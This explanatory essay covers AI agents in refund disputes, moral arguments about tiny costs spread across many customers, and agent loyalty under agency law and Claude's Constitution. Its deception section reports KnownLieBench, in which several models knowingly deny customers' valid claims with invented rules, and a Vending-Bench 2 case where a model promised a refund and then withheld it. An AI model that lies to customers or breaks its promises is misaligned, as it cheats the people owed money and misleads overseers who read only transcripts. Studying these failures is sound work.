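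Customers' personalities made a small difference. Borkakoty and colleagues scored each conversation on how far it served the customer's goals and how far it served the company's interests. The balance between the two favoured customers slightly more if they were extraverted (correlation 0.08) or neurotic, meaning prone to worry and distress (0.11), and slightly less if they were agreeable (−0.05). Even the largest of these correlations explains only about 1% of the variation in results.

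The evidence is also weaker than the number of conversations suggests, because the 1,600 conversations involved only ten invented customers. Each result about personality therefore depends on comparing a few characters who also differed in other ways. Refusal rates for men and women were almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.6%.

If the effect is real, a polite customer who accepts the agent's first answer gets less than an anxious one who argues, although both have the same right to a refund. Human clerks probably give in to persistent customers as well, but they differ from one another. A company that uses one model for every conversation would favour the same kinds of people every time. Agreeable customers would also help pay for refunds they were less likely to get themselves.

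The agent's personality mattered more than the customer's. Borkakoty and colleagues instructed some agents to be very helpful and others to be direct. In all four models, the very helpful agents refused the fewest requests and the direct ones refused the most. Instead of a refusal, customers got a full refund, part of the money or a conversation with a human employee, depending on the model. A company might choose one of these styles only to make its agent sound friendly or efficient, without realising that the choice also affects who gets money back.

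Clearer rules helped here too. When the researchers added explanations of how to interpret each unclear clause in a sample of 80 scenarios, the average rating for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. Dictating the outcome worked less well because it sometimes forced an agent into a decision that contradicted its own reasoning.

A company may still want some flexibility, since no policy can anticipate every claim. But it could require its agent to treat similar cases alike and to pass unclear ones to a person. The agents in these simulations already passed cases to a person in about 16% of conversations.

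### Agents that deny what they know a customer is owed

Refusing a valid claim can be an honest mistake, as with the passengers who kept their delayed bookings. It is worse if the agent knows the company owes the money and lies to avoid paying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test designed to distinguish such lies from mistakes in eight kinds of dispute, including shop refunds, delayed deposits, cancelled subscriptions and health-insurance claims.

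Before each conversation, the model sees the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to their original payment method. The researchers count lies only when the model answers correctly and the customer is entitled to the money or other remedy. The model then talks to a simulated customer under one of two sets of private instructions. One gives it a business goal that favours the company but doesn't mention lying, and the other tells it to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. In one example, the company owes a customer a refund to their card, and the model refuses it by inventing a rule about opened packages.

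The test covered 18 models in August 2026. The table shows ten of them, with results averaged over customers who started with low, medium or high trust in the agent:

| Model | Released | Lied with only a business goal | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 1% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 2% | 37% |
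| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2026 | 4% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 13% | 87% |
| Grok 4.3 | 2026 | 24% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 38% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 48% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 53% | 86% |

Given only the business goal, the 18 models lied in about a quarter of cases on average, but their rates varied greatly. A company could probably tell GPT-5.5 to save money without making it lie to customers, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro might respond to the same instruction by lying, even if the company never asked it to. Newer models weren't always more honest. With only a business goal, Gemini 3.5 Flash lied three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers had replaced several of these models by late 2026, so the rates may not apply to their successors.

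DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did well in Ng and colleagues' complaint tests, where it had no reason to deceive anyone. An agent can therefore handle complaints skilfully and still be dishonest when the company's interests conflict with the customer's.

Simulated customers who trusted the agent were much more likely to lose out because of its lies. All the customers could look up the policy, but the trusting ones checked it less often. With only a business goal, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of cases at every level of trust, but its lies succeeded in about 25% of all cases with trusting customers and about 8% with wary ones. The researchers designed how the customers would react, so these figures don't predict how many real people would be fooled. But someone who doesn't know their rights, or assumes that a company's agent will state them correctly, is probably in the same position as the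 trusting customers.

The incentive in these tests was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. The researchers also trained a few models to favour the company, and this did not significantly increase how often they lied. Training them to be honest made them lie less often. These were small experiments on openly available models, so much longer training in saving the company money might still make an agent less honest.

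A more open-ended simulation suggests what can happen when an agent is told to pursue only profit. In Vending-Bench 2, which Anthropic uses to test its models, a model starts with $500, runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs, which created the test, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had promised a customer a small refund and then decided not to pay it because every dollar mattered. The model had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which is more extreme than what most companies would ask of a customer-service agent. The result still shows that an agent can promise a refund and then not pay it, which a company that reads only the transcripts wouldn't notice.

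The money an agent saves this way may slightly benefit other customers, since some of it could eventually lower prices. If the jacket shop refused a valid $120 refund, each of its 100,000 customers would save at most 0.12 cents, while the person owed the refund would lose $120. That person would also have paid for the return policy through the shop's prices.

### Whether people lie more to machines

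The company's agent might also affect how honest customers are. Someone who would be embarrassed to lie to a clerk about never having worn a jacket might find it easier to lie to a chatbot.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) describes two earlier experiments that suggest this happens. Cohn and colleagues found in 2022 that people cheated significantly more when they dealt with a machine than with a human, even if the machine had human-like features. People who wanted to cheat also preferred to deal with a machine. Biener and Waeber found in 2024 that people reported random draws more honestly to a human than to a chatbot when the result affected their pay. One likely reason is that people care what another person thinks of them and don't expect a machine to judge their character.

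In those experiments nobody could detect the lies, but a shop can inspect a returned jacket. Protte and Mir Djawadi tested what happens when people might get caught. They asked 170 laboratory participants to draw a number privately and report it. Higher numbers paid more, but a check could expose a false report and lead to a large penalty. Some participants knew that a human would do the checking, and others knew that an algorithm would. Only half of the groups knew the rules for checking.

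Roughly 40% to 60% of participants in each group cheated. Cheaters who knew the rules exaggerated by about the same amount whether a human or an algorithm checked their reports. Among cheaters who didn't know the rules, those checked by the algorithm exaggerated by 0.7 more on average and tended to report the highest number.

This result is less certain than it sounds. Only 82 people cheated, about 20 in each group, and the difference between the human and the algorithm was barely statistically significant. A person still looked at the number each participant had drawn, even in the groups with an algorithm. Participants could also lose their own money if they got caught, whereas a customer with a bad claim often loses only the refund.

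The findings still give companies a reason to explain how they check claims. A customer who knows that someone will inspect the jacket has little reason to treat the agent differently from a clerk. If the agent approves some returns and refuses others for no obvious reason, as the models did with Amazon's unclear clauses, customers may see a false claim as a gamble. A shop could say that it inspects every jacket for wear without saying what the inspector looks for, since those details would mostly help cheats.

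Nobody in these experiments had an AI assistant to lie for them. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they can delegate a task to a machine by giving it a vague goal. If a customer's agent then submits the claim to a company's agent, the customer neither states the lie nor faces anyone who might disapprove of it. The two effects could add up, although someone who has left the lying to an assistant may not care much whether a person or a machine receives the claim.

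## Whether very small costs to many people add up morally

If an assistant gets a full refund for the worn jacket, each of the shop's 100,000 customers loses at most 0.07 cents. None of them could detect the loss, and probably none would complain if they could. Philosophers disagree about whether losses this small matter at all and, if they do, how to weigh them against a benefit one person would clearly notice. Most of their examples involve pollution, voting or eating meat, but the problem is similar because each act has almost no effect on any other individual, while many such acts together have a large effect.

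Leaving aside the dishonesty of hiding the wear, the question is how much the cost itself matters.

### Adding up the losses

The simplest answer is to add the costs together. A hundred thousand losses of 0.07 cents come to $70, so an agent that wouldn't take $70 from one stranger's bank account shouldn't take 0.07 cents from each of 100,000 accounts.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two of the mistakes in its chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" are ignoring effects on large numbers of people because the effects are very small, and ignoring them because nobody can perceive them. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each have one victim and turn a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any one turn makes, but together the turns cause severe pain.

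The torturers then change their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. If unnoticeable effects couldn't make an act wrong, these "Harmless Torturers" would be doing nothing wrong, which Parfit considers absurd.

A similar argument works for money. Suppose that losing 0.07 cents because someone returned a worn jacket leaves a customer exactly as well off as before. The same must then be true of the loss from the second jacket, the third and so on. If all 100,000 customers return one and the shop passes on the full loss, each customer loses $70 in small amounts that supposedly made no difference. Losing $70 does make people worse off, so either some of the small losses matter individually or they matter together.

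Parfit considered that each torturer might do wrong by adding slightly to the pain of a thousand people, or by belonging to a group that together causes great pain. These explanations can give different answers if only one torturer acts, turning each switch once when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. Parfit was inclined to think that the lone torturer also acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed, so he preferred to appeal to what the group did. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) admitted that "the mistake was mine" and withdrew that appeal.

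Money is an easier case than pain, because 0.07 cents is a real amount even if nobody notices it. Parfit's example of commuters is closer to the jacket case. Someone who drives to work instead of taking the bus saves a little time but slows the traffic, perhaps delaying a thousand other people by two seconds each, or more than half an hour in total. If most commuters ignore such delays, they all spend longer getting to work.

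But the driver takes more time from other people than the driver saves, whereas a refund mostly moves money from some people to others. If the worn jacket is worth as much to the shop as to the customer, the only net loss is the cost of handling the return. If the customer will never wear the jacket again, the return could be a net gain because somebody else gets to wear it, although the customer could achieve that by selling it second-hand.

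Adding up the small costs therefore gives a weaker objection to the refund than it first appears. The objection is stronger if the shop responds with inspections and refusals that cost honest customers more than the shop lost. If the customer is poor, $70 may do that person more good than 0.07 cents each would do for 100,000 better-off people, which weakens the objection. Most people would still hesitate to say that it is acceptable for a poor customer to secretly take the money, which suggests that something besides the total matters.

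### Whether one claim makes any difference

A shop won't change its prices over a single jacket, so one refund seems to cost other customers nothing, not even 0.07 cents.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that acts that seem to make no difference often have a small chance of making a large one. His main example is buying a chicken from a butcher who orders another crate of 25 each time 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens to the order, so the expected effect is one chicken. Parfit had similarly argued that nuclear engineers would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

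The same reasoning applies to the jacket. Suppose the shop reviews its prices once a year and adds 10 cents to every item for each full 1,000 worn jackets it has taken back. It sells 700,000 items a year, so each 10-cent increase costs customers $70,000. If the shop took back 5,430 worn jackets, it adds 50 cents. It would have added the same amount after 5,429, so no single claim changed the price. But if it took back exactly 5,000, each claim made a difference, because one fewer would have saved customers $70,000.

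A customer who has no idea what the total will be has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the second situation:

*expected cost to customers = 1/1,000 × $70,000 = $70*

The expected cost of a claim is 0.07 cents per customer, the same as if the shop adjusted its prices after every claim. If the shop waits for *T* claims before raising prices, each claim has a 1/*T* chance of triggering an increase that costs customers *T* × $70 in total, so the expected cost is still $70.

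Kagan thinks even the torturers' victims must have thresholds. Suppose someone asks a victim "Are you in pain?" after each turn of the switch. The answer is "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so at some point one more turn must change it. Each torturer therefore risks causing a noticeable difference. Kagan doubts that pain can increase without the victim noticing, so he needs this argument more than Parfit does.

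Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the chance of one purchase making a difference is often much smaller than Kagan assumes. He describes a man who sells between 14,000 and 16,000 paper T-shirts every month and always prints 20,000, and who would print more the next month only if he sold over 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that buying one T-shirt won't affect how many he prints. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers, so one person's purchase may have an expected effect close to zero.

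The jacket shop could have a buffer too. It might take back between 4,000 and 6,000 worn jackets every year, set its prices accordingly, and reconsider those prices only if the number passed 8,000. Then one more claim almost certainly wouldn't affect prices.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept the T-shirt example but doubt that most purchases are like it. They cite an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. The expected effect of a million purchases is the sum of the expected effects of adding them one at a time, so each purchase adds an average of 0.76 chickens. One purchase can have much less effect only if others have more, and a typical shopper has no reason to think theirs is unusually ineffective. A supermarket worker who knows exactly when the store reorders might have such a reason.

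This reply works for the jacket only if large numbers of claims affect prices or policies. They probably do, but nobody has measured the effect on prices well enough to give a figure like 0.76.

Budolfson's objection also has less force for refunds than for T-shirts. One more T-shirt sale may not change production, because the seller would otherwise have got rid of the spare shirt. But if the shop's prices don't rise after a refund, its owners still bear the $70 loss. The objection can therefore show only that the cost of one refund doesn't fall on other customers.

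### Helping without making a difference

The philosopher Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that a single act can help even when it has no realistic chance of changing the outcome. Many people who vote in a large election think their vote does something towards getting their candidate elected, without imagining that it will decide the result. Nefsky thinks they are right, because making progress towards an outcome doesn't require making the difference between that outcome and another.

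Another of Parfit's examples illustrates her point. A thousand people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart, which will share the water equally among a thousand wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. Adding a pint can help while it is still possible that too few people will contribute. Once the cart is full, adding another is pointless because the water would only overflow.

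A customer who keeps a jacket after wearing it could similarly help to keep prices down, even if the shop would have charged the same either way. But Nefsky thinks the duty to help in such cases is imperfect, meaning that people have to do their part enough of the time but not on every occasion. Someone concerned about climate change should often enough choose not to drive, but one Sunday drive need not be wrong. By the same reasoning, a customer who normally keeps worn clothes might do nothing wrong by returning one jacket, at least as far as prices are concerned.

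An assistant with many users has less room for exceptions than one person does. If it returned a worn jacket whenever a user asked, it would be like someone who drives every day, even if each user asked only once. It could satisfy an imperfect duty by refusing most of these requests, but it would then need a fair way to choose which users to help.

Nefsky's account may also give people only a weak reason to act. If the shop has almost certainly settled its prices for the year, keeping one jacket contributes very little, and a gain of $70 could easily outweigh that contribution. Budolfson thinks expected value fails in these cases, so Nefsky's account may not do much better. *What is the point of helping?* also argues that if people have a reason to act in such cases, it isn't the one Nefsky identifies.

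### When small losses shouldn't count

If small losses always add up, enough of them can outweigh even the most serious harm to one person. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains a well-known example against this view. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. The station could free him at once by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes, or leave him there until the match ends in an hour. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching.

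Frances Kamm imagines a case where we can save only one of two strangers, and saving one of them would also cure a third person's sore throat. She thinks something as trivial as a sore throat shouldn't decide who lives.

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) develops this idea into a principle. Each person whose well-being is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more that person stands to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Weaker claims count only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count.

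Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, adds a test for whether a weaker claim counts against a stronger one. It counts if the person who holds it could reasonably put their own interest ahead of a stranger's stronger claim, while giving their own interest as much extra weight as morality allows. Someone may spend their own money on avoiding paraplegia rather than on saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a mild headache, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh a death.

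In an online survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve reports, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% thought that neither could, and only 4% thought that both could. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages may not apply to the general public.

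The principle seems to fit a traveller who needs an airline to make an exception. She has a non-changeable ticket to visit her father next month, but he dies and the funeral is on Friday. She can't afford a new ticket. Moving her to an earlier flight would cost the airline $200 in lost sales, or 0.02 cents for each of its million passengers. No passenger could decently insist on keeping 0.02 cents if it meant she missed the funeral, so their losses don't count against her.

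Adding up the costs and benefits will usually give the same answer, because attending her father's funeral probably does the traveller more good than $200 would do for everyone else. In the headache example, each extra person adds another headache, but changing one ticket costs $200 in total however many passengers share it, so a larger airline only makes each share smaller.

The two approaches differ more when helping one person is extremely expensive. Suppose the airline could get the traveller to the funeral only by chartering a plane for $100,000. Each passenger's share would be 10 cents, and it would still seem petty for a passenger to insist on keeping it. If such small losses never count, the airline should charter the plane. Most people would probably think it doesn't have to, which is a reason to let small financial losses add up even when the benefit to one person is serious. Voorhoeve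 limits his discussion to public action against naturally occurring harms to health, so the principle may not apply to airline tickets.

Surprisingly, the principle also favours refunding the jacket if the other customers' losses are too small to count beside the wearer's gain. The wearer would gain $70, while each other customer would lose 0.07 cents, and few people would refuse to give up that much so that a stranger could have $70.

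The reasoning has probably gone wrong at an earlier step. The wearer wants the $70 but has no particular right to it, having already used the item in a way the policy excludes. The bereaved traveller has no contractual right to a free change either, but she has a serious need and isn't trying to recover money for something she has already enjoyed. A principle about whose well-being is at stake can't distinguish these cases unless it also covers whether a person's demand is legitimate.

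Other critics object to ignoring small losses even in medical cases. Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that doing so conflicts with other judgements most people accept, such as that enough severe mutilations are worse than one death. It also seems that enough cases of a slightly less serious injury are worse than those mutilations. Repeating this step leads through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If each group of injuries is worse than the one before, and "worse than" is transitive, some enormous number of headaches must be worse than one death.

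Norcross adds that people already accept trades of this kind. They sometimes support a higher speed limit, which makes travel more convenient for many drivers but leads to a few more deaths.

Defenders of the limit can reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" always carries through the chain, but both options have drawbacks. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's principle can require people to choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends the general approach against a related charge of inconsistency from Patrick Tomlin. The dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for refunds than for hospitals, because refund decisions rarely involve choosing between saving a life and preventing a very large number of trivial harms.

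### Taking a free ride

Someone who rides a half-empty train without a ticket may cost nobody anything noticeable. Many people still think this is unfair, because the other passengers have paid for a service that the fare dodger gets for free. If that view is right, an act can wrong people even if none of them suffers a measurable loss.

H. L. A. Hart set out the principle of fair play in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), and John Rawls developed it in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). According to this principle, people who restrict what they do to follow the rules of a shared scheme have a right to expect similar restraint from others who benefit. Rawls added that the scheme must be just and that people owe this duty only if they have accepted the scheme's benefits.

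Customers who wear their jackets and keep them are restraining themselves in this sense. If enough of them returned worn jackets, the shop couldn't afford to accept unworn ones for 60 days. The wardrober benefits from a lenient policy that depends on other customers' honesty, but doesn't show the same restraint. This objection applies however small each customer's loss is.

Robert Nozick rejected the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it, playing records and telling stories. You have enjoyed listening for months when your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up a day to run it, even if your enjoyment outweighs the loss of the day, because people can't create a duty for you just by providing a benefit you never asked for.

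This objection is weaker against the wardrober. The neighbour in Nozick's example could hardly avoid hearing the music, but the wardrober chose the shop, bought the jacket under its published policy and is now trying to use that policy.

A better objection is that a shop isn't a cooperative scheme. Its customers have a contract with a for-profit company, and most of them have never thought about what they owe one another. Some honest customers keep their worn jackets only because returning them is too much trouble. The fair-play argument is most convincing for schemes that people knowingly maintain together, such as a shared kitchen, and it only partly fits a shop. Breaking the shop's conditions would still wrong the shop, whether or not customers have a duty to one another.

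In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) doubts that fairness or group membership alone can solve the problem of tiny contributions, as some philosophers hope. If adding a pint of water would be useless to the thirsty men, it's hard to see why adding it would count as doing one's part. Fairness and similar considerations can strengthen the reason to contribute, but only if there is already some reason to think that contributing could help. The jacket case meets this condition fairly easily, because keeping the jacket saves somebody $70.

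Fairness also complicates the traveller's case. If a changeable ticket cost $50 more, other passengers paid for the flexibility she now wants for free, and some may have done so because they had an elderly parent. The airline could reduce the unfairness by charging her the $50, or remove most of it by publishing a bereavement rule that covers every passenger.

A guest who uses a guarantee in an unusual but honest way, like the Hampton guest who complained about a mooing cow, isn't free-riding, because every guest has paid for the same promise.

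### Judging the rule instead of the single claim

People often object to small abuses by asking "What if everyone did that?" Kagan distinguishes two moral tests based on this question, neither of which depends on whether a single act makes a difference. Under the first, an act is forbidden if it would be disastrous for everyone to act that way. Under the second, rule consequentialism, an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them.

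If all 100,000 of the shop's customers wore and returned a jacket, the shop would lose $7 million. If it passed the full loss on to them, each customer would pay back the $70 they had gained. If handling each return cost another $27, everyone would end up $27 worse off than if they had all kept their jackets. In practice, the shop would stop accepting returns long before then.

Immanuel Kant's version of the test is whether a plan could still work if everybody adopted it. His example is borrowing money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and the plan would fail. Returning a worn jacket as unworn works only because the shop usually believes its customers, so it fails Kant's test in the same way.

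The question of what would happen if everyone did the same is usually hypothetical, since one customer's decision to return a worn jacket doesn't make 99,999 others do it. It is much less hypothetical for an AI assistant that 20,000 of the shop's customers use, because reasoning that leads it to hide the wear in one conversation will probably lead it to do the same in many others.

This also weakens the objection that one claim makes no difference. Under the earlier pricing rule, 20,000 extra claims would raise the price of every item by $2. They would also exceed a buffer that could absorb only 8,000. An assistant's developer therefore doesn't need Kagan's argument about small chances, because the assistant's conduct as a whole has a large and fairly predictable effect.

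One weakness of universal rules is that the result depends on how one describes the act. If everyone returned everything they bought, the shop would close, but this doesn't make it wrong to return a coat that doesn't fit. A customer could also describe the act too narrowly, by proposing a rule that allows returns only for people who wore a blue jacket to a cousin's wedding in May. So few people would qualify that the rule would cost almost nothing. A sensible rule has to mention the features that matter, such as whether the customer wore the jacket and told the shop, and leave out those that don't.

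It also matters how many people are likely to do the same. Nefsky points out that people could get crushed if everyone in a city walked down one quiet street at the same time, but this is no reason for one person to avoid the street. She uses the example against a theory about belonging to merely possible groups, but it works equally well against a crude "what if everyone did that?" test. An assistant should therefore consider how many of its users are likely to make a given request, since thousands may want to return worn clothes but hardly any will complain about a cow.

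A rule that works well if everyone follows it may work badly when many people don't. If all customers were honest, a shop could stop inspecting returns and save a lot of trouble. But if its agent acted as though all customers were already honest, dishonest ones would take advantage of it. The agent needs rules that still work when some of the claims it receives are false.

The test can also forbid an act that is known to be harmless. Kagan imagines a caller who proves to a shopper that buying one more chicken won't affect any order. He concludes that his own theory would allow the purchase, but someone who follows the best general rule might still refuse. When a customer has reliable evidence about an isolated case, refusing can look like following a rule for its own sake. An assistant rarely has such evidence, because it usually can't see how many similar requests other users are making.

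For the bereaved traveller, the relevant rule covers everyone in her situation. If 2,000 of the airline's million passengers needed a similar change each year, at $200 each, the total would be $400,000, or 40 cents per passenger. Many passengers would probably pay that for the same protection. A rule that let anyone change a cheap ticket just by claiming hardship would cost far more and might lead the airline to stop selling such tickets. The agent could ask for simple evidence, such as a funeral notice, although some honest travellers may not have any yet.

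The table compares the verdicts on the cost to other people, leaving aside the lie about the jacket and any duties an agent has to the person or company it works for. It assumes that the traveller and the hotel guest both tell the truth.

| Approach | Worn jacket returned as unworn | Bereaved traveller who wants a free ticket change | Hotel guest kept awake by a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all losses, including small chances of large ones | Usually wrong, mainly because of handling costs and stricter policies; a poor customer's gain could outweigh these | Allow it if attending the funeral does more good than $200 would do for others | Pay; the guest gains about what others lose, and later guests may benefit |
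| Help enough of the time | One return may be acceptable, but a habit or an assistant's general practice isn't | An occasional exception is acceptable | No objection |
| Ignore losses that are trivial beside one person's claim | Favours the refund, unless the wearer's demand for the money is illegitimate | Allow it, however many passengers share the cost | Pay |
| Fair play | Wrong, even if nobody notices the loss | Allow it if other bereaved passengers get the same treatment; charging the $50 difference would be fairer | Pay; all guests have the same promise |
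| Judge the general rule | Wrong, because everyone would lose if all customers did it | Allow it under a rule limited to genuine bereavement | Pay; the promise covers any honest dissatisfaction |

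## What an agent owes its user and what it owes other people

People who act for someone else may usually favour that person's interests. An estate agent who gets the seller a higher price makes the buyer pay more, and few people think the agent should have sought a compromise price. An AI assistant could claim the same permission when it asks for a refund on the worn jacket. Agency law and professional ethics allow this loyalty within limits, and AI developers have written their own rules.

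### Loyalty in agency law

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised American agency law in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). An agent's main duty is loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. For example, an agent can't secretly take money from the other side or work for the principal's opponent without permission. Agents must also take reasonable care and pass on information the principal would want. A customer's human assistant would be disloyal if they noticed that the customer qualified for a $15 credit but kept quiet to save the shop's other customers money.

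The duty of loyalty doesn't require an agent to follow unlawful instructions, and an agent who commits fraud is personally liable to the victim. The principal is also liable if they authorised the fraud, and often even if they didn't, provided the agent appeared to speak for them. If a human assistant told the shop that the jacket was unworn when it wasn't, both the assistant and the customer could be liable.

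Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the Restatement's description of the agent, the principal and the third parties with whom the agent deals. The shop is one of these third parties. The agent need not argue the shop's side but must not defraud it. The shop's other customers have even less protection, because the agent never deals with them. An agent is liable to outsiders only for breaching a duty owed to them, and nobody has a general legal duty to keep a stranger's prices low. Agency law therefore protects the other customers mainly through the shop's right not to be deceived, and the cost to them of an honest claim is legally irrelevant.

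The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so an AI assistant can't owe these duties itself. The customer or a company is responsible for what it does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

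Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than applying it directly to software. They find that computer science has neglected two of the law's main concerns, loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train the corresponding duties into AI agents. They also point out that AI agents often act through a company's software interface, which can limit what they do. For example, a shop's system could refuse to accept a return until the agent answers a question about wear.

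Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, add that customers can give an agent only the privileges they already have. Someone who isn't allowed to return a worn jacket can't gain that right by sending an assistant to do it.

Conflicts of interest are harder to judge when one assistant serves many people. If 20,000 of the shop's customers use the same assistant, some of the cost of each refund falls on the assistant's other users. American lawyers face a similar problem when they represent competing businesses in unrelated cases, because one client's success may hurt another's profits. Under their professional rules, this ordinarily isn't a conflict of interest. By that standard, an assistant can pursue one user's refund without consulting the rest.

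The comparison is weaker when all 20,000 claims rely on the same generous policy. The assistant is then more like a lawyer with a conflict of interest, whose clients are all suing a company that can't afford to pay everyone. Each user wants a refund, but they may all prefer that the shop keep offering refunds.

### When an advocate may argue only one side

The lawyer Henry Brougham gave the best-known defence of one-sided loyalty in 1820, when he told the House of Lords that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world", the client. Charles Fried, an American law professor, made a gentler case in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976). Fried argued that people are entitled to care more about their friends than about strangers, and that a lawyer is a friend for a limited purpose. In his view, a lawyer may therefore use an unfair law to a client's advantage, because the legal system is to blame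 for the unfairness, whereas a lawyer who lies is personally to blame.

American lawyers are known for one-sided loyalty to their clients, but their professional rules draw a similar line. Lawyers can't knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side or help a client commit fraud. They generally don't have to volunteer facts that hurt their case, and in a negotiation they can bluff about the lowest offer the client would accept. A lawyer could ask the shop for a goodwill refund without mentioning what it costs other customers, but couldn't falsely claim that the jacket was unworn.

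The usual justification for letting lawyers be one-sided is that somebody equally one-sided opposes them and a neutral person decides. A refund dispute has only some of these checks:

| Check in court | Refund dispute |
|---|---|
| Someone argues the other side | The company does, but nobody directly represents its other customers |
| A neutral person decides | The company decides first; a card issuer, arbitrator or court may review the decision |
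| Each side can demand evidence | The shop can inspect the jacket, but the customer rarely sees the shop's records |
| Lying can lead to serious punishment | The usual penalty is losing the refund or, at worst, the account |
| The loser can appeal | Few people would bother over $120 |

AI agents may weaken these checks further. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public research papers and documents about AI agents for clear descriptions of how someone could monitor an agent's actions, stop them, correct them or challenge them. Monitoring records were clearly described in 37, but a way to recover from a wrong action appeared in only two, and a way to challenge an action in one. The researchers chose unusually detailed documents, and companies may have safeguards they don't publish, so the figures don't show how rare these safeguards are in practice. They suggest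 that developers write much more about recording what an agent did than about helping the people it affected.

When a judge hears only one party, American lawyers must disclose all the important facts they know, including those that hurt their client. Other customers are similarly absent from every refund dispute. The shop partly makes up for their absence, since it also wants to know whether the jacket is worn, but it has less reason to check carefully if it can pass on its losses.

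In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Applbaum argues that calling an act "advocacy" doesn't stop it from also being deception, so it still needs a justification that makes sense to people outside the profession. He also doubts that a system's good overall results are enough to justify wronging particular people. Those people need some reason to accept the practice themselves.

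Other customers could probably accept hard but honest bargaining, because they can also bargain or use an assistant to do it. They have much less reason to accept assistants that lie, since most of them would then face higher prices or stricter inspections.

Joseph Heath, another philosopher, is more favourable to self-interest, at least in markets. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), Heath argues that companies may compete hard because competition tends to produce efficient prices, which benefits everyone. This justification does not apply when a company profits from a market failure, such as by polluting or hiding a product's defects. Ethical companies should therefore not exploit market failures, even when doing so is legal.

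Heath writes mainly about companies, but the argument extends to customers. A buyer who bargains the shop down to $90 for the jacket is competing in the ordinary way, even if the shop earns less and other customers eventually pay slightly more. A buyer who hides the wear on the jacket is benefiting from knowing something the shop doesn't, which is a classic market failure. On this view, whether a claim is wrong depends on how the customer gets the money, and a cost to others isn't enough to make it wrong.

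Heath's view of loopholes is stricter than lawyers' ethics. A lawyer could exploit a badly worded return policy without saying anything false. A customer who followed Heath would also ask whether using the loophole would defeat the purpose both sides had in making the deal.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its general-purpose models to have. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should follow within limits, from other people whose interests it should consider. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. This guidance fits the shop well, but it fits the shop's other customers less well because they aren't part of the negotiation.

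For cases where a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break safety codes. The law provides something like a safety code against the lie about the jacket, but no similar code limits how much an honest claim may cost other customers.

The constitution lists several factors for weighing harm, including how likely and severe it is, how many people it affects, whether they consented and whether Claude causes it directly. A loss of 0.07 cents per person is very mild, but it affects 100,000 people. The constitution doesn't explain how to combine severity with the number of people affected. Multiplying the two gives a total loss of $70, while considering only the loss to each person makes the harm almost nothing.

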